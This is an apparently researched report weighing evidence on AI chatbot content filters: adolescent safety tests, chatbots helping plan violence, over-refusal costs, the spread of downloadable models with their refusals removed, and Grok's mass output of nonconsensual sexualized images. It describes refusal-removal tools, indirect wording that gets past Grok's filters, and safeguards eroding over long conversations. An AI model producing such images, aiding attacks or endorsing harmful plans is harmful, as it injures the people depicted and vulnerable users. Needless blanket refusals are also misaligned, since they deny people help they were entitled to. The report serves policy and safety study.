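Tests of finished products are closer to what users experience but make it harder to isolate the effect of a filter. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, compared 15 companion apps with 10 general assistants. A researcher posed as a teenager in three situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two pediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

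| Rating | Companion apps (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Response was appropriate | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| Recognized that the user needed more help | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11.1% | 73.3% |

These differences are too large to be chance, but their cause is unclear. All 10 general assistants had a published policy on self-harm, compared with 7 of the 15 companion apps, so fewer safeguards are a plausible explanation. But companion apps may also run on weaker models, and their makers design them to keep a relationship going. Companion apps are not necessarily unfiltered either, and the researchers left out services with pornographic content, which probably removed some of the most permissive ones.

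Some of the bad answers had little to do with missing content restrictions. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a chatbot that told a simulated victim of sexual assault that her actions might have "attracted unwanted attention". A filter that blocked the subject would have prevented that reply but left her with nobody to talk to, when she needed a better answer. Brewster cautioned that his team hadn't compared the chatbots with real clinicians, so the ranking of the two groups of chatbots is more reliable than any judgment of how good either was.

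A smaller test, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, presented 10 chatbots with six harmful plans from fictional teenagers. The two companion apps endorsed 58% of the plans, and the eight chatbots playing the role of therapist endorsed 25%. The 58% is weak evidence about companion apps in general because only two were tested. All 10 chatbots responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity". That failure matters more than the 58%, because a filter looking for explicit words would also have missed the euphemism.

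The most detailed outside test of Grok, by Common Sense Media, gives no rates. Between November 2025 and January 2026, its testers tried the app, the website and the @grok account on X, using accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17. They avoided sophisticated tricks that most teenagers wouldn't know. They found that Grok diagnosed mental illnesses, discouraged users from getting professional help, and produced sexually violent language with Kids Mode switched on. In long conversations, Good Rudi, a red panda companion meant for teenagers, began replying in the voices of the adult companions and gave access to sexual role-play.

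That is evidence of sexual content reaching minors, which is a different problem from sexual content about minors. xAI reports that it filters requests for CSAM, but Common Sense Media's account doesn't include how often Grok's chatbot refused them. It shows that a restriction can wear off during a long conversation, which a test of single questions can't detect.

Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page lists Grok's risk as "unacceptable", ChatGPT 5's as high and Claude's as moderate. This order is consistent with looser products being riskier for teenagers, but the ratings combine many things, including privacy and age checks. Common Sense Media (2025) also found failures in restricted products. The mainstream chatbots it assessed for teenage mental health responded better to explicit mentions of suicide than to warning signs scattered through a conversation.

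Restricted chatbots also did badly on violence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test 10 popular chatbots in late 2025, using accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the 18 scenarios included school shootings and political assassinations, and that eight of the 10 chatbots would help. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%.

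Neither Grok nor Nomi was among the 10, so the test can't show whether unfiltered systems are worse. Perplexity and Claude both restrict content but got opposite results, so having a filter is a poor predictor of whether a chatbot will help plan an attack. Gizmodo fairly called the findings limited in "scope and statistical rigor". Some of the help was ordinary information, such as a map of a school campus, that became alarming only because of what the user had said earlier, so a filter that examined each request separately would have had no basis for blocking it.

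### Harmless requests that filters block

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on most of the tests above. Sokhansanj counted even gibberish as non-compliance, so a broken model would have looked safe. To measure over-refusal, researchers need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test in which many chatbots refused to engage with questions as innocent as "What is suicide?" It also describes a study in which only 4% of answers to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice. The reviewers, who have no reason to defend Nomi, think developers may have made chatbots so cautious that the chatbots miss chances to help. This supports Nomi's complaint about blanket refusals.

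The same review describes chatbots that showed crisis resources to people at lower risk but missed people whose high risk was more obvious. Loosening such a filter would reduce the false alarms but leave more people in danger without help, and tightening it would do the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, a developer needs a system that better distinguishes the two groups.

Brewster's results count against the simple complaint that policies on sexual content block help with sexual health. Nine of the 10 general assistants had such policies, compared with 8 of the 15 companion apps. Yet the general assistants gave far more appropriate answers overall, and the ratings were similar across the three scenarios. The policies evidently didn't stop most of them from helping a teenager who described an assault. The test is weaker evidence of how they would answer an adult's blunt question about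 sex, which isn't an emergency and may get a more reluctant response.

The best evidence is on political questions, which restricted chatbots refuse less often than their critics might expect. Grok 4 was the most willing to answer in an audit by The Future of Free Speech, but most of its rivals also rarely refused, so its users gain little from the difference. Refusals are also the easiest failure to count, and a chatbot that never refuses a political question could still leave out one side's best argument.

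Unmodified models developed in China often answered Sokhansanj's political requests about China, though less often than Western models did. He suggests that it is difficult to train a model to respond flexibly and still follow China's rules. Models altered to remove refusals complied more often with these requests, but also with requests involving fraud. Removing refusals therefore restores some lawful speech, as Hartford says, but it also removes the refusals that protect other people.

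There is much less evidence on fiction and security research, even though novelists are central to Hartford's argument. Nous Research's RefusalBench suggests that a writer would meet fewer refusals with Hermes 4 than with GPT-4o. But the benchmark consists of requests that leading models usually refuse, so it can't measure how often a novelist would be refused in ordinary work, or what share of the refusals were mistakes.

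A fair test of how filters handle fiction would pair requests that differ in one respect. One request might ask for a frightening scene in which a character builds a bomb, and the other for the same scene with working directions. A good filter would allow the first and block the second. A developer could write a hundred such pairs on the subjects its users write about in a few days, and would learn more from them than from a published score.

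### From an answer to an injury

None of these tests observed anyone being hurt. A dangerous answer causes an injury only if a real person asks the question, gets a usable answer, and acts on it in a way they otherwise would not have. Compliance rates measure only the second step. A model that complies with 1% of harmful requests but has hundreds of millions of users may therefore do more harm than one that complies with 80% but whose users never make such requests.

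Publishers of downloaded models can't see users' conversations, so evidence about the other steps is largely anecdotal. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that several X users said they had made pornography with altered models, and that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack. The second claim is alarming if true, but it may be a boast.

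Surveys can reach real users, but they depend on memory and honesty. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Leading chatbots handle explicit requests about self-harm well, so this figure is far higher than one would expect. The teenagers may have used other products, or had long conversations in which the safeguards weakened. Some may have counted a clumsy reply as encouragement. The figure covers chatbots in general, so it can't be attributed to unfiltered ones.

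The best way to find out whether filters prevent harm would be a randomized trial that assigns people to the same system with or without its filter and follows both groups. There appears to be no such trial. Zuromski and colleagues found no study, randomized or not, that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk.

An ethics committee would probably not let researchers give suicidal people a chatbot with no crisis response. Suicide is also so rare that a trial would need an enormous number of participants to detect a difference. But researchers could safely test smaller questions. They could assign healthy adults to chatbots with strict or loose rules on violent fiction and measure their satisfaction, or compare two ways of offering a helpline and count how many people call.

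### What a false alarm costs

Until someone runs such a trial, a developer can use arithmetic to estimate which safeguards are likely to be worth having. Suppose a service has 100,000 weekly users, of whom 0.15%, or 150 people, are at risk of suicide. Its crisis response appears for 95% of those people and, by mistake, for 1% of everyone else. All of these rates are assumptions.

| | Crisis response appears | It does not appear | Total |
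|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 142 | 8 | 150 |
| Not at risk | 999 | 98,851 | 99,850 |
| All users | 1,141 | 98,859 | 100,000 |

The detector correctly clears 99% of users who are not at risk, but only one in eight of its alarms is correct. People who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many more false alarms than correct ones. The safeguard is worth having if the benefit to each person it correctly identifies outweighs the disruption to the seven others it interrupts.

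If the crisis response is a helpline notice, it does little harm to the seven people who see it without needing it. The notice would be worth showing even if it helped only a few of the 142 people at risk who saw it.

If the system refuses, all seven lose the answer they wanted. They might include a nurse checking a symptom or a widow writing about her husband's death. The person at risk also loses the conversation. Refusing clearly helps when someone at risk asks for a method, because the answer could be dangerous. That is a reason to refuse requests for methods and to show a notice when a user mentions suicide in any other way.

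The 0.15% is a realistic starting point for a general chatbot. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure leaves out anyone at risk who didn't say so clearly. It is also weekly, so the mistakes add up. Over a year, at the assumed error rate, the service would interrupt ordinary users about 52,000 times. If the mistakes fell at random, roughly 40% of ordinary users would see at least one. They could tolerate a mistaken notice, but a mistaken refusal would infuriate them.

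A companion app may have more users in distress. If 1.5% of its users were at risk, ten times the original assumption, about six in ten alarms would be correct. Alarms could therefore be correct most often on companion apps, even though these apps seem least suited to a crisis response because their users want an uninterrupted relationship.

The system would probably catch fewer than the assumed 95% of people at risk. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test in which chatbots responded inappropriately to indirect signs of suicide risk at least 20% of the time. If the system caught only half of those at risk, it would reach 75 people, and one in 14 alarms would be correct. A notice would still be a small burden, but it would miss the other 75 people at risk.

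Even when a chatbot correctly recognizes a crisis, suggesting a helpline may not help. The same review describes interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported calling a helpline after the chatbot suggested one, and some found the suggestion distressing. The reviewers still consider offering such resources the bare minimum. They work for Crisis Text Line, an American helpline, so they had little reason to play down the value of referrals.

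## Studies of uncensored models people can download

Nobody can see what people do with a downloaded model, so researchers have studied public activity, namely who uploads uncensored models, who copies them, and what software other people build on them. Most of this happens on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and GitHub, where programmers share code. The studies are good evidence that the models are easy to get and hard to withdraw, but much weaker evidence of what people use them for.

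### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026 with their safety training deliberately removed. It counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies. The copies are compressed to run on ordinary consumer hardware, which makes them more practical for many people.

The people who make uncensored models are mostly not the people who redistribute them. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. At least 1,011 accounts redistributed models, but three of them made 52% of the copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 2,905 copies and takes requests from the public. Another belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, most of them not uncensored, so some of this copying comes from a general conversion service rather than from opposition to filters.

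In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj used his own list of search terms and found the same concentration. In his count, which ended in September 2025, mradermacher hosted 18.5% of the 8,608 model pages and accounted for 21.5% of recorded downloads.

Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but popular models have many and obscure ones may have none. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people, or more than nine each.

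### Why takedowns fail

If Hugging Face removes an original model, copies on other accounts stay up, and both those copies and any files people have already downloaded keep working. Other websites may also host the model. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues checked five other hosts and found 33% of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face.

Removing a major redistributor ought to have more effect, since a few accounts do most of the copying. Triangle104 had made 936 copies, 11% of the total, when 10a Labs collected its data, but the account and its models have since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs writes that the models persist elsewhere, but doesn't report how many it found or who removed the account. Someone could still search for all 936, which would be a better test of takedowns than any published so far.

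Producers can also replace models that a host removes. A tool released in late 2025 automated the removal of refusals, and the number of new originals then rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the American public radio network NPR that he was working to keep the tool available in case hosts take down altered models.

Civitai, a site for sharing image generators rather than chatbots, changed its policy in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded many of them again on Hugging Face. If 5,000 came back, they were at most a tenth of those deleted, so the takedown may have made most of the models harder to find. It did little for the people depicted in the models that reappeared,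 because one model can produce any number of pictures of someone.

A takedown can't make a popular model unobtainable, then, but it can make the model less convenient to get, and convenience seems to matter. 10a Labs found that programmers were publishing about 30 applications a month built on uncensored models in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the jump in new models and coincided with the spread of Ollama, a service that lets programmers install a model with one command. Of the applications 10a Labs found, 43% mention Ollama and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin models, which Ollama offers, power 30% of the applications. If Ollama dropped them, a determined programmer would find them elsewhere, but others might settle for the models Ollama still offered. This is a guess based on timing, since nobody has tried removing them.

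### Venice.ai's model in other people's hands

Commercial models spread the same way. Venice.ai commissioned the creator of Dolphin to alter a model from the French company Mistral. The project page, *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, gives the aim as "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B" for use within Venice. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to models, gives the release date as July 9, 2025 in its listing, *Venice* (2025).

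Anyone else could download the weights too. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face, made by the accounts that copy hobbyists' models. On GitHub it found 77 projects that used this model or Venice's paid service for developers. They included chatbots, coding assistants, and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot that its sellers advertised on criminal forums.

Venice can ban customers of its own service, but not someone running a downloaded copy of the model at home. The figure of 77 includes both projects Venice could cut off and projects it couldn't, so it doesn't show how much control the company gave up.

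Dolphin and Venice later made a role-play model together, and Dolphin published it as *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* in a compressed format, so hobbyists didn't have to repackage it. Venice could have offered its customers both models without anyone releasing the weights. A company can stop running an unfiltered service, but it can't undo the release of an unfiltered model.

### How many models, and how many users

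Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, including compressed copies. They couldn't install and test every candidate, and many model pages don't indicate whether the model refuses requests. But the pages often list a model's parent and training data, and a model descended from an uncensored one is probably uncensored too. So they mapped these links among 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, labeled 2,436 of the models from their descriptions, and trained a neural network to infer the rest.

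To check the results, researchers gave 55 harmful requests to 84 models labeled uncensored and 22 labeled censored. The models labeled uncensored answered 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for those labeled censored, and the researchers concluded that all 84 uncensored labels were correct.

The gap is large enough to show that the labels mean something, but not that all 11,598 are right. The researchers tested only 48 randomly drawn models, 12 for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, along with the parents of those 48. They counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, so an unusually worded refusal would have passed as compliance. They also gave no minimum score for counting a model as uncensored.

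Lin and colleagues identified 8,647 of the 11,598 models as compressed copies of other models, which leaves about 2,950. That is close to the 3,471 originals 10a Labs counted, so the two studies agree more closely than they appear to from their headline numbers.

The download figures have a more serious problem. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, even if it never had any. Their most downloaded example is Mistral's ordinary 7B model, with more than 19 million downloads. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* describes it as a pretrained base model with no moderation mechanisms. A base model hasn't yet been trained to refuse requests, so nobody had removed refusals from this one.

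One reason to include base models is that criminals can use them too. WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, an older base model. But programmers also build many other kinds of products on base models, including chatbots that refuse some requests, so the nineteen million downloads of Mistral's model don't show that nineteen million people were looking for an unfiltered chatbot.

This choice has a large effect on the total. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million altogether. Seven standard models from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI account for about 73 million of these, or 40%. Sokhansanj, who searched for signs that somebody had altered a model, recorded 43.1 million downloads across his collection. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

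The 43.1 million downloads could come from far fewer people. Hugging Face's download figures are "not deduplicated by user", according to its *Publisher Analytics*. The site counts every request for certain files, according to its *Models Download Stats*, so someone who copies a whole page of compressed versions adds several downloads at once. A user who changes computers may add another. The figures can also undercount users, because an operator can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

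Lin and colleagues also report that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models, 1,916 in all, as violating its content policy. They misread the label they counted, which marks a model as "not for all audiences". Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains how uploaders can add the label themselves, and visitors can click past the warning it produces. Hugging Face's staff sometimes ask for it, as no-mad did in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*. The 16.5% therefore includes both models whose uploaders volunteered the label and models that the company noticed, so it does not measure the share of rule-breaking models that Hugging Face caught.

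### What counts as malicious

Both studies also looked at applications built on uncensored models. 10a Labs examined 1,643 on GitHub. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. It classed 25% of all the applications as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues examined 229 applications on GitHub and 52 that ran as websites.

| Applications studied | Classed as malicious | Built for hacking or malicious code |
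|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs, GitHub (1,643) | 411 (25%) | Not reported separately |
| Lin and colleagues, GitHub (229) | 14 (6%) | None |
| Lin and colleagues, websites (52) | 43 (83%) | 10 (19%) |

Lin and colleagues classed 83% of the websites as malicious, but the share falls to 19% if only hacking and malicious code count. They treat sexual role-play and sexual storytelling as cybercriminal activities, and 37 of the 52 websites offered sexual role-play, which many adults would call entertainment. Their search method also raised the share, because two of the seven directories they searched specialize in adult chatbots. On GitHub, all 14 applications they called malicious were for role-play or storytelling, including one that imitates Hitler. They thought most of the other 215 had benign purposes.

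However, some of the role-play goes beyond harmless adult fiction. Lin and colleagues report that 29 of the 37 role-play websites (78%) included characters that users could employ for sexual scenarios involving children. This is a loose test because it counts how characters could be used, and the researchers don't say how many were explicitly children. Still, concern about the category is more than prudishness. A better study would have counted sexual content about minors separately from sexual content about adults.

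Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, ran on renamed Dolphin models. It banned role-play involving child sexual abuse and had begun removing such material, but Lin and colleagues found that users were disguising characters to get around the ban. Because Muah.AI operated the service, it could at least see the material and act on it.

10a Labs' figure of 25% is harder to break down. Its definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe almost anything an ordinary chatbot refuses. It classed the remaining 75% as ambiguous and had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarizes documents with a Dolphin model would count as ambiguous at best.

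10a Labs' published totals leave many of the malicious applications unexplained. Even if all 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators it counted were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 malicious applications must have been something else. Including all 92 sexual role-play and storytelling projects would still leave at least 53 unexplained.

A single AI model did the classifying, and 10a Labs acknowledges that no human checked its accuracy. Cybersecurity tools are especially easy to misjudge because a program for testing a company's defenses can look much like a program for attacking them. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read the GitHub projects and keep only the classifications they agreed on. Their 6% is therefore more reliable for the projects they found, though their sample is much smaller and they searched differently.

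Neither percentage measures how much people use the applications. GitHub users can bookmark a project with a star, and 10a Labs' 1,643 applications had a total of about 11,600 stars. That is an average of seven each, but one hacking tool had 201. A few popular applications could account for most of the use, harmful or otherwise.

### Users and the people they might target

None of this research followed users or identified anyone injured by an uncensored language model. Lin and colleagues came closest to documenting crime. They searched 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Some advertised services for hacking or writing malicious code, and in others experienced users taught beginners to build their own. This is good evidence that criminals want the models, but the researchers didn't trace any listing to a completed crime.

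NPR describes a similar case: a forum user wanted an AI model for scam calls, and another user recommended a tool for removing refusals. It is unknown whether anyone made the calls. If they did, the people who answered could not have known which model wrote the script, so there could be many victims who don't appear in any of these studies.

The evidence of harm to depicted people is stronger. 404 Media reports that users made pornography of real people with models from Civitai, without the consent of those depicted, which harmed people who weren't users themselves. But the models were built to copy particular faces, so the case is weak evidence about the risks of a chatbot that rarely refuses.

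Users could also come to harm. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that he worries less about the information some altered models supply than about their enthusiastic responses to violent plans, which might encourage someone with no other company. His concern came from demonstrations rather than an actual case. Lin and colleagues found 237 models whose descriptions mentioned self-harm or mental health, but they put both subjects in one category, so their figures don't distinguish models meant to comfort people from models meant for self-harm role-play.

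The one documented harm to users came from a data breach, not from a missing filter. Hackers took data from Muah.AI, and Lin and colleagues cite a news report on the users' prompts it contained. Someone running the same Dolphin model at home would not have had their prompts stored in a company database.

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analyzed discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit community for people who run models on their own machines. Members valued privacy and control, liked to experiment, and didn't want to depend on platforms that kept changing. They also complained that local models were hard to learn and performed worse than commercial ones. Their reasons for running local models match Hartford's argument about the owner's machine, but the benefits are self-reported rather than measured.

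But these are mostly reasons to run a model locally, which a person can do with a model that still refuses some requests. The benefits of removing the refusals are less well documented. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that unrestricted models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter said that police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks. These uses are plausible, but neither man gave an example of an uncensored model solving a problem that an ordinary model had refused to help with.

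## How many sexualized images Grok made, and of whom

Grok's images are easier to study than those made with downloaded models because the chatbot posted millions of them publicly on X in the winter of 2025–26. Several groups sampled these images, and their estimates of the share that were sexualized range from 41% to 65%, mostly because they used different definitions.

### How the image tools changed

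Grok was undressing women in photographs months before the practice became notorious. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 article from 404 Media about Grok doing this in public on X. In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy" mode for adult content. *Grok's 'Spicy' Feature lets you Generate Sexually Explicit Images* (Adarsh, 2025) described it as a paid feature that produced sexually explicit videos. By then xAI had a private tool that could generate nudity and a public account that would alter a stranger's photograph when someone asked in a reply.

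On 29 December Musk announced that X users could edit any image on the platform with one click, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). The person who had posted the image didn't have to agree. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in The New York Times, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. The new button and Musk's post came too close together to tell how much each contributed to the increase.

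X then limited image generation on its site to paying users, on either 8 or 9 January (sources differ on the date). This excluded most of the people who had been using it. The European non-profit AI Forensics reported in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that verified users had made only 22% of the images before the change. But Futurism (2026) pointed out that paying users could still generate images undressing anyone they liked.

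Experts disagreed about whether requiring payment would deter abuse. Henry Ajder, who studies deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit research group, argued in *Grok'd* that billing details make it harder for a banned user to return. It also found that anyone could still use Grok's website without logging in or paying. A CIR staff member used the site to alter a childhood photograph of themselves so that it showed them in a bikini.

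On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine. PBS reported that X would also block such images in places where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok on X now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction didn't cover Grok's own app or website.

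### The estimate of three million

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that also tested chatbots on violent plans. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each image was photorealistic, whether it was sexualized and how old the person looked. Staff then checked every image of an apparent child by hand. CCDH found that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualized and that 101 of those probably showed children, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

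To get totals, CCDH multiplied each share by the number of images Grok had posted, which its figures put at about 4.62 million:

- All sexualized images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million
- Sexualized images of children: 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Over the eleven days, the larger total averages about 190 images a minute and the smaller about one every 41 seconds.

The published table has no error range, but one can be calculated from the counts. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error for the larger total would be about 30,000 either way (at 95% confidence). The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images, and its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

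GPT-4.1-mini's classification errors affect the larger total more than sampling error does. Red Hot Cyber reports that the model achieved an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that really were sexualized with the share of sexualized images that the model flagged. If all the errors were false alarms, the true total would be about 2.7 million. If they were all misses, it would be about 3.3 million. Both figures assume that the score applies to the judgment about sexual content and holds for the whole sample.

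The figure of 23,000 is more likely to be too low than too high. The hand check removed adults whom the model had misclassified as children, but it couldn't recover children misclassified as adults, and staff kept only images of people who were clearly minors. The figure also excludes about 9,900 cartoon images of children, which CCDH counted separately.

None of these ranges accounts for uncertainty about what counts as a sexualized image. CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. Musk's bikini picture would qualify. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH didn't consider the prompts, so its total doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented people. Some users may also have edited photographs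 of themselves. Nobody has counted how many of the images showed a real person who hadn't agreed, so the reference to "millions of nonconsensual sexualized images" in Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026) may be true but is unconfirmed.

### Other counts

AI Forensics published the first count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). It covers 20,000 images that Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, mostly before the worst of the surge. Google's Gemini classified the images, and a manual check of 100 gave the same proportions. People in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, appeared in 53% of the images.

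Conger and colleagues counted only sexualized images of women. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through one AI model to find pictures containing women and another to decide which were sexual, and reviewed a selection by hand. They called their result, at least 41%, conservative. Bouchaud's higher figure, 53%, includes men. Women made up 81% of the people he found in minimal attire, so about 43% of all his images showed women in minimal attire, which is close to Conger and colleagues' result.

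CCDH's 65% is higher than Bouchaud's figure partly because it includes men and partly because it counts sexual poses as well as clothing. It also covers later dates, when more users had learned that Grok would make such images.

Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, tracked the account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). She measured in the middle of the surge, so her lower rate probably reflects a stricter definition or a less complete collection.

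| Who counted | Dates | What counted | Share of images | Rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65% | 190 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec–8 Jan | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | 139 |
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | Not estimated |
| Oh | 5–6 Jan | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | Not reported | 112 |

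The AI-detection company Copyleaks found a much smaller number, roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator. Copyleaks counted only images that it considered nonconsensual in the stream it observed, so its figure doesn't conflict with the others.

There seems to be no independent academic count of the sexualized images Grok made. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudified images on the message board 4chan, cites the estimate of three million, so it adds no new evidence about Grok.

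### The people in the pictures

Most of the people depicted were young women, and few were famous. In Bouchaud's sample, the median apparent age was 22.5 for women and 31.5 for men. Gemini recognized a public figure in 6% of the images, most often men such as Donald Trump, Musk and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Gemini would have missed minor celebrities, but the great majority of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or people with small followings.

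The people making the requests appear to have been mostly men. About 83% of the faces in their profile pictures looked male, though only 30% of the pictures showed a face. The proportion was nearly the same when estimated from first names.

Bouchaud also analyzed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person mentioning Grok hadn't written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions, and perhaps not many more, were requests for images, so many of these people were only asking Grok a question. (AI Forensics' later brief mistakenly describes all 50,000 as image requests.) Even so, the pattern suggests that few people were editing their own photographs.

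Users targeted men too. CIR examined 1,625 requests from a single hour on 7 January, 72% of which concerned women. Nearly all the requests about women were sexual, compared with two-thirds of those about men. In other requests, users asked Grok to make men look fat or childish, or to turn them into racial caricatures. CIR found its sample by searching for keywords, so these proportions apply to abusive requests rather than to all requests made to Grok.

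AI Forensics found that 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but most of these people were not in revealing clothing. Bouchaud checked by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. Some of the children in these images looked younger than five. CCDH's share was about three times as high, but it used a broader definition and later dates. With numbers this small, any difference in how researchers judge age also has a large effect.

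These are all counts of images, and one woman might appear in dozens of them. Nobody has published the number of people depicted.

### Whether the restrictions held

The restrictions worked far better on X than elsewhere. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Much of that drop must have come before X announced its ban on the 14th, so xAI had probably already tightened Grok's restrictions without announcing it. The paywall may also have helped by changing who was requesting images.

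X was slower to remove the existing images. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. Even after X took down a post, people with the image's direct address could still open it.

Little had changed on Grok's website. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reported that free accounts in Britain and the United States could be used there to remove clothing from two pictures of men. Bouchaud told WIRED that the site could still generate photorealistic nudity, which Grok on X could not. AI Forensics also examined 2,000 conversations with Grok in mid-January and reported that the overwhelming majority of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity. Its brief doesn't explain how it chose the conversations, so the finding may not hold for Grok's users as a whole, although Desmarais (2026) reported it for Euronews as a finding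 about Grok's user-generated content.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test by Reuters. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people in the photographs hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance.

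In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable. Grok called a request inappropriate only seven times in the whole test. Some of the other times it didn't produce the requested image, it returned an error message or pictures of somebody else. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts every time. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity, so the test doesn't show whether Grok would have refused that.

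In April 2026 NBC News found dozens of sexualized AI images of real women that users had posted on X over the previous month. That is far below January's volume, though reporters searching by hand will miss many images. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* relays a later WIRED investigation, in which researchers said xAI's newer filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the filters, which is decent evidence that the filters had some effect, since these users were trying to get the images. But WIRED also found that some users got explicit material past the filters by wording their requests indirectly.

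No one appears to have repeated the Reuters test in late 2026. In November the company said its protections were designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people. Testing new prompts on the app, the website and X would show how often they refuse such requests.

### Arrests, reports and suspended accounts

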